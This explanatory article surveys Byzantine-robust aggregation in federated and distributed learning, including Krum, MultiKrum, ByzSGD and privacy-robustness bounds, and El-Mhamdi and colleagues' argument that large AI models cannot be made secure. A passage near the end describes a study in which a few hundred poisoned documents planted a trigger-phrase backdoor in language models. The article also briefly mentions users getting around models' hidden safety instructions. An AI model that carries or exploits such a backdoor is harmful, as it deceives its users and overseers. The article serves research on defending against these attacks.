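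No rule can bring the coefficient below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). In a small example, sixteen hospitals send 0 and four send 1, and the server knows that up to four may be Byzantine. If the four that sent 1 are lying, all honest hospitals agree on 0, their spread is zero, and a rule with a finite coefficient has to return 0. If four of the hospitals that sent 0 are lying instead, the honest values are twelve zeros and four ones, with an average of 0.25 and a spread of 0.1875. The server receives the same twenty numbers in both cases, so it returns 0 again. Its squared error is then 0.0625, a third of the spread, which matches the bound of 4/(20 − 8).

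The same ambiguity limits training. A theorem by Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, which Gaucher and colleagues restate, assumes that the spread of the honest gradients is at most *G*² + *B*² times the squared length of their average. *G* describes disagreement that remains even at the best model, and *B* describes disagreement that grows with the gradient. For any method there is then a case in which the squared length of the final gradient is at least:

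(*G*²/4) · *f*/(*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*)

With 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine and *B* = 0, this is *G*²/12, however long training lasts. The breakdown point also falls as *B* grows. The usual limit is half, but if *B*² = 2, no method can give a useful guarantee once more than a quarter of the workers are Byzantine.

When few workers are Byzantine, rules such as Krum have coefficients well above the floor. With one Byzantine worker in a hundred, the floor is about 0.01, but Krum's coefficient is at least 0.98 because it returns a single vector instead of combining several. In 2023, Allouah, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing. Before applying a rule, the server replaces each vector with the average of the *n* − *f* vectors nearest to it, including itself. For 6, 7, 8, 10 and −20, the four honest values all become 7.75 and the false one becomes 0.25, so Krum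 now returns 7.75. Mixing reduces the coefficient to the order of *f*/*n*, which is within a constant factor of the floor. Bucketing is a similar method that averages vectors in random groups.

MultiKrum became more popular than Krum long before anyone had bounded its coefficient. The 2017 preprint had left open whether averaging the vectors with the best scores was safe. Guerraoui's group published convergence proofs for MultiKrum in 2019, but under the older definition, which assumes that honest vectors all come from the same distribution. In February 2026, Bareilles, Bouaziz, Fageot and El Mhamdi, in *Byzantine Machine Learning: MultiKrum and an Optimal Notion of Robustness*, gave the first proof that its robustness coefficient is finite. Their version of the score counts one more neighbour than the 2017 rule. For 20 workers and 4 Byzantine ones, their formulas give these bounds:

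| Rule | Coefficient is at least | Coefficient is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.33 | no general limit |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.8 |
| MultiKrum, averaging 16 vectors | 1.33 | 4.4 |

MultiKrum has the better guarantee, but the ranges overlap, so the bounds do not settle which rule is better in the worst case. The experiments that Bareilles and colleagues cite favour MultiKrum in both robustness and speed. Bareilles and colleagues also show that an earlier analysis of Krum was loose, although it had been presented as tight.

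### Without a trusted server or a common clock

So far the server has waited for every worker before taking a step. Kardam, which the group introduced in 2018, updates the model as soon as a gradient arrives. It has no set of vectors to compare, so it judges each worker by its behaviour over time. One filter checks how fast a worker's gradient changes relative to the change in the model, and rejects the gradient if this rate is unusually high compared with other workers' rates. Another stops any worker from contributing too often, so that about half of any 2*f* consecutive accepted gradients come from honest workers. Kardam also shrinks gradients computed on an old version of the model. El Mhamdi thought the limit on frequency was probably stricter than necessary. But the group proved that without any such limit, no method of this kind can tolerate even one Byzantine worker if delays are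 unbounded.

The server may also be Byzantine. El-Mhamdi and colleagues replaced it with several servers, each holding a copy of the model. Honest servers may receive gradients from different workers, so their copies drift apart. The group's algorithm, ByzSGD, limits the drift and regularly pulls the copies together by taking medians of the servers' parameters. To combine gradients, it uses minimum-diameter averaging, which finds the group of *n* − *f* gradients whose two most distant members are closest together, and averages them. The 2017 preprint had rejected this idea because it takes too much computation. There are 4,845 possible groups when 4 of 20 workers are Byzantine, but about 17 trillion when 10 of 100 are. However, the method tolerates noisier honest gradients than Krum does.

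*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (2021), which Guerraoui co-wrote, studies learning without servers, among participants who have different data, no common clock and no reason to trust one another. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues proved that learning in this setting is equivalent to "averaging agreement", in which participants start with different vectors and must end up close to one another and to the average of the honest participants' vectors. Any solution or impossibility proof for one problem therefore applies to the other. Minimum-diameter averaging gives nearly the best possible accuracy but requires at least 6*f* + 1 participants to tolerate *f* dishonest ones. A second method, which discards extreme values in each coordinate, needs only 3*f* + 1, the same number as in the Byzantine generals problem. The group had set the old agreement protocols aside in 2017,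 but this equivalence showed that learning does require a weaker form of agreement.

### What robustness costs

The group also built software to measure these methods on real machines. AggregaThor (2019) added MultiKrum and Bulyan to TensorFlow. Its overhead over ordinary TensorFlow was 19% with MultiKrum, which gives the weaker guarantee, and 43% with Bulyan, which gives the stronger one. Garfield (2021) extended the work to PyTorch, multiple servers and networks with no server. Communication slowed training much more than the robust rules did, and protection against Byzantine servers added more overhead than protection against Byzantine workers. Unlike protection against simple crashes, robustness also reduced accuracy.

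ByzFL, a Python library that EPFL presented in 2025 with the French research institute Inria, lets developers simulate attacks on federated learning and test defences. Flower, a federated learning framework developed outside the group, includes both Krum and MultiKrum. Its *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* uses the 2017 method of counting neighbours but applies both rules to the workers' model parameters instead of their gradients.

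Most of the theory concerns performance on the training data, but users care about performance on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025) compares Byzantine workers with workers that follow the protocol but have poisoned data. Earlier research had found similar guarantees for the two on training data. The paper instead examines how much a model can change when one honest training example changes, since a model that depends heavily on single examples tends to do worse on new ones. The extra instability is proportional to *f*/(*n* − *f*) with poisoned data, but with Byzantine workers it can be at least of the order of the square root of *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), which is larger and grows without limit as their share approaches half.

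The difference arises because a Byzantine worker can watch the honest vectors and react during training, while a poisoned worker has to fix its dataset before training starts. In the proof, Byzantine workers push the model one way and stop as soon as they detect that a single honest example has changed, so the runs with and without that change end with models that are far apart. Boudou and colleagues prove this lower bound for one robust rule, and only when at least a third of the workers are Byzantine. Below a third, they have an upper bound and numerical tests.

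## Can large AI models be made secure?

Krum and its successors suit training in which the server knows how many participants it has and roughly how many may be Byzantine. Large language models learn mostly from text that companies collect from the web, and nobody knows how many of the people who wrote it mean harm. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues argue in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) that no such model can be both highly accurate and secure. Guerraoui is one of the eight authors, who revised the paper in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. "Safety" in the title means keeping people's data private and resisting data poisoning, not preventing AI systems from pursuing goals their designers did not intend.

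### The case for impossibility

The argument starts from the premise that there is too little verified text to train large models, so developers use whatever ordinary people write. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that all books together contain about 10¹³ words, while a billion people who each type a page a day produce a hundred times as much in a decade. Half the training data for PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, came from conversations on social media.

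The models also memorize much of this data. They tend to perform best when they have enough parameters to fit their training examples exactly, and theoretical work suggests that some tasks can't be learned well without memorization. Finally, the people who supply the data disagree. Some will complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with Roger Federer and others with Serena Williams, and collecting more text from each of them won't remove the difference.

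At each step of training, the gradient is an average of vectors computed from different users' data. In one simple learning problem, where the loss is the squared distance between the model and each user's vector, the best model is the average of those vectors. A method that could securely solve every learning problem could therefore securely compute an average. If secure averaging has a minimum error, no general method of secure learning can avoid it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that training a particular language model is unlikely to be easier than the worst averaging problem, but this argument does not prove it.

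They then give two lower bounds on the error, one for poisoning and one for privacy. The proof for poisoning works like the example of the twenty hospitals, where the server could not tell a lying minority from an honest one. Suppose there are *N* users, up to *f* of them malicious, and no user's vector is longer than Δ. All but *f* of the users send a vector of length Δ pointing left, and the remaining *f* send one of the same length pointing right. If the small camp is lying, the honest average is the vector pointing left. If *f* members of the large camp are lying instead, it lies further to the right, by 2*f*Δ/(*N* − *f*). The server's single answer can't be closer than half that distance to both averages, so in at least one case:

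squared error ≥ (*f*/(*N* − *f*))² · Δ²

Privacy here means differential privacy at the level of the user. Removing all of one user's data may change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of *e*^ε, plus a small allowance δ. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and at ε = 3 it is about 20. The system has to add noise to hide any one user's contribution, and more parameters require more noise. An earlier theorem shows that with *d* parameters, the squared error is at least on the order of *d*Δ²/*N*², ignoring a logarithmic factor and a factor that grows as the privacy requirement becomes stricter.

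### Can bad data do as much harm as a bad gradient?

The poisoning bound assumes that malicious users can send any vector, but someone who posts text online can't, because the developer computes the gradients. Engineers have therefore objected that the Byzantine model is unrealistic when trusted companies own the machines.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues answered this objection for one type of system in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022). In personalized learning, each user has a local model, and a shared global model draws on all of them. An attacker who wants to pull the global model in some direction by sending false gradients can instead work out which local model would exert the same pull, and then label many examples the way that model would. The system learns the local model from these examples and so produces the harmful gradient itself.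 Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that a poisoned dataset can achieve almost exactly what any steady gradient attack can.

In some of these systems, a single user could steer the global model to any target, because a local model's pull grew with its distance from the global one, as in a plain average. A penalty that limits each user's pull prevented this. But the equivalence theorem requires a system that reliably learns a user's model from enough of that user's data, and convex loss functions, which have no suboptimal minima where training can get stuck. Linear and logistic regression meet these conditions, but neural networks generally do not have convex losses. The theorem therefore supports using Byzantine theory to study poisoning, but it does not prove that the theory applies to language models.

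### How large is the error?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the poisoning bound with a model of 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in a thousand. The squared error then can't be smaller than about 10⁶. This is small relative to the vectors, because the example assumes that Δ² grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so Δ² is 10¹². The error is therefore about 1,000 in vectors up to 1,000,000 long, a relative error of about 0.1%. Spread evenly over all the parameters, it would be 0.001 in each, where a typical entry is about 1. The researchers don't make this comparison, but it follows from their numbers.

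The example therefore does not show that a large model must be inaccurate. As a fraction of Δ, the minimum error depends only on the share of malicious users, not on the number of parameters. It is 11% if a tenth of the users are malicious and 50% if a third are. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a share of one in a thousand "extremely optimistic", since Facebook removed about six billion fake accounts in 2019. Their conclusion is much stronger if a large share of the data is false, but the reason is then the amount of false data rather than the size of the model.

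El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that an accurate private model needs far more users than parameters, which is impossible with trillions of parameters. But dividing their privacy bound by Δ², to express it in relative terms, leaves *d*/*N*², so the number of users only has to be far larger than the square root of the number of parameters. For 10¹² parameters, the square root is a million. With a billion users, the relative error from one private average would be about 0.1%, leaving out the two other factors. With a million users, it would be about 100%. Real training is harder because it computes many averages, and each one uses up some of the privacy allowance.

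Another objection is that the bounds describe a worst case that real data may not come close to. Security researchers usually plan for the worst case because an attacker will look for it. However, an attacker chooses only the false vectors, and the poisoning bound also depends on the possibility that honest users are split into two opposite camps. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that an honest majority is enough for secure learning if everyone's data comes from the same source and each user supplies plenty of it. Engineers can also limit Δ by clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length. In an experiment from a 2025 paper that Guerraoui co-wrote, the limit was 2.25 for a model with 431,080 parameters, whereas growth with the square root of the number of parameters would suggest a length of about 650. But clipping also shortens the gradients of honest users with unusual data.

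A small error in the average can still be harmful, though. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted the same few hundred documents in each training set. All the models learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behaved normally without it, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted documents made up fewer than two words in a million of the largest model's training data.

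Such a tiny share could be almost negligible under the averaging bound, but that bound measures how far the overall result moves, while a hidden trigger changes what the model does in one rare situation. The clean text, however much there was, probably contained nothing to counteract the planted behaviour. So El-Mhamdi and colleagues were right to worry about poisoning, but their theorem does not explain the danger that Souly and colleagues found. The experiments planted only a simple behaviour, however, and much larger models might respond differently. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

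### The call for a moratorium

El-Mhamdi and colleagues ended their paper by calling for a moratorium on the large-scale deployment and commercialization of large AI models by companies and governments, objecting in particular to rushed releases. They also asked regulators to presume that a large model breaks the law on data protection or discrimination until its developer shows otherwise, as regulators already do with aircraft and medicines. In a footnote, they added that Google's approval process had long delayed the paper because one of them was also affiliated with the company.

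They found that none of the usual remedies guaranteed security. Developers can train a model further on better data, or begin every conversation with hidden instructions to behave well, but users soon found ways around the instructions. Testing can't cover every input, since about 15% of each day's Google searches are new. Even differential privacy protects only what a person contributes, and relatives, friends and colleagues may reveal the same facts. American police identified the "Golden State Killer" through relatives' DNA, without having his own on record.

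These criticisms support the demand for proof better than the theorems do. A regulator can require evidence that a model is secure without proving that security is impossible. A general moratorium needs a stronger argument, because it would also cover uses where an occasional leak or false answer does little harm.

### Privacy and robustness together

Many systems need both to protect privacy and to resist bad participants. A group of hospitals, for instance, may not want the server to learn about individual patients. In *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) assume a server that follows the rules but tries to infer private information from the messages. Each participant therefore adds random noise to its gradient before sending it. The noise spreads out the honest vectors, which makes a Byzantine participant's vector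 harder to distinguish from them.

With *n* participants who each hold *m* data points, and ignoring logarithmic factors, they proved that the error is at least of the order of:

*d*/(ε²*nm*²) + (*f*/*n*) · 1/(ε²*m*²) + (*f*/*n*) · *G*²

The first term is the error from requiring privacy alone. The last is the error from requiring robustness alone, where *G* measures how much honest participants disagree. The middle term is the extra error from requiring both, and it equals the first term multiplied by *f*/*d*. With 10 Byzantine participants and a million parameters, it is only 1/100,000 of the first term. More data per participant reduces the first two terms but not the last.

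So the conflict between privacy and robustness is real but can be small. In 2021 Guerraoui and colleagues conjectured that combining the two was impractical, because the number of examples used in each round would have to grow with the size of the model. The later paper attributes this conjecture to the strict definition of robustness they took from the Krum paper. Whether the conflict is small also depends on the aggregation rule. Taking the median in each coordinate can multiply the middle term by *d*, while the rule that Allouah and colleagues used to match the bound takes time that grows exponentially with *f*.

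Privacy itself still greatly reduces accuracy, because every participant adds its own noise. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) reduce this loss with shared secrets. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random seed and uses it to generate the same noise, which one adds to its gradient and the other subtracts. The noise hides each gradient from the server but cancels when the server adds the gradients together. Participants also add a little noise of their own, in case others pass their secrets to the server.

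Noise shared with a Byzantine participant may not cancel, so the error still grows with *f*. Its main term is on the order of (*f* + 1)*d*/(*n*²ε²). With 100 participants, 5 of them Byzantine, this is about six times the error with a fully trusted server, compared with a hundred times when all the noise is independent. The server also needs a rule that works with noisy vectors. The proposed rule finds the direction in which the vectors differ most, gives less weight to the vectors that cause the difference, and repeats. Unlike the 2023 rule, it runs in a reasonable time.

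In tests with 5 attackers among 100 participants, the method classified 83% of handwritten digits and 72% of clothing images correctly. Averaging did equally well with a trusted server and no attackers, but with independent noise it reached about 30% at best. However, privacy in these tests was very weak, with ε at 27.8 for the digits and 39.6 for the clothes, so removing one participant could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than a trillion. The 2022 paper had criticised values of 3 and called for values far below 1. The method clearly improves the trade-off, but these experiments do not show that it gives useful accuracy with strong privacy.

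### Users who want to influence the result

Many people who distort data want a system to favour their own views or products, not to destroy it. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2021), in *Strategyproof Learning*, look for methods under which such users gain little or nothing by misreporting their preferences. If three users want the values 4, 5 and 9, the average is 6, but the third can raise it to 9 by reporting 18. The median stays at 5 whatever that user reports above 5. The group's system, Licchavi, similarly limits each user's influence on each coordinate of a shared model. It is strategyproof when the loss can be split into a part for each coordinate. Otherwise there is no general guarantee, though with many users the group can calculate a limit on the possible gain from lying. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) discusses a drawback of treating coordinates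 separately. If three voters each want to spend a whole budget on a different project, the median for every project is zero. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the three votes, gives each project a third but offers weaker protection against strategic voting.

### "Impossible" in 2023 and "yes" in 2025

Guerraoui spoke publicly about these problems before ChatGPT was launched. Avis d'experts lists an appearance in December 2018 on whether flaws in algorithms endanger society, and another in April 2022 on manipulated online reviews. In an interview on 29 November 2023, a year after the launch, he said that ChatGPT "sometimes talks nonsense" because not enough care had been taken with the data. This partly explains the errors, but a model can also give false answers about subjects its data hardly covers.

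On 14 March 2025, Guerraoui gave a keynote called *The AI Paradox: Safety vs Performance* at Insomni'hack, a Swiss security conference. The title restates the trade-off in the 2022 paper. But he sounded more hopeful the following month, when EPFL interviewed him about ByzFL, the group's testing software. He asked whether people can build trustworthy AI "without trusting any individual source of data", and he and his team answered yes.

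The two positions are compatible. The 2022 paper argues that a model can't be both secure and arbitrarily accurate when its users disagree widely, while the "yes" means that a system can limit the damage from bad data if it accepts some loss of accuracy. The "yes" also relies on an honest majority. Guerraoui told EPFL that "the majority of data is good", so a robust system doesn't need to trust any particular source, but it still depends on most of them. The 2022 paper was less confident about this, warning that generative AI makes fake accounts much easier to run and that malicious users might not remain a minority. This remains a serious gap in the optimistic answer for text from the open web. The answer is much better suited to a few dozen hospitals that know one another.

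In the same interview, Guerraoui said that the biggest challenge was getting from "an animal circus" to something people can trust in the real world. A poor film recommendation does little harm, but a mistake in diagnosing cancer or controlling an aircraft can kill. He worried that it might take big accidents before the public and policymakers understood that existing AI should not be used in medicine, transport or other critical applications.

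This is too broad as a statement about all of medicine. In a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening, radiologists who used AI detected more cancers than radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. The AI was useful in a critical application, with radiologists supervising it.

But the trial tested accuracy on ordinary patients. Nobody planted false examples in the training data or tried to set off a hidden trigger, and a model with such a trigger could perform just as well until someone set it off. The trial therefore does not resolve Guerraoui's concern about bad data. Mammography is also an easier case than the language models in the 2022 paper, which contrasts them with image classification, where people usually agree on the right label.

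Guerraoui suggested that Switzerland, with its reputation for reliability, could develop a certification system that uses software like ByzFL. This is a more modest version of the 2022 demand that developers prove their models secure before selling them. Simulated attacks could reveal weaknesses that a clinical trial would miss. However, as El Mhamdi said of experiments in general, passing such tests can't prove that a system will resist the next attack. A stronger guarantee would require the certificate to state how much of the data may be bad, and someone would have to check that the real share is lower.
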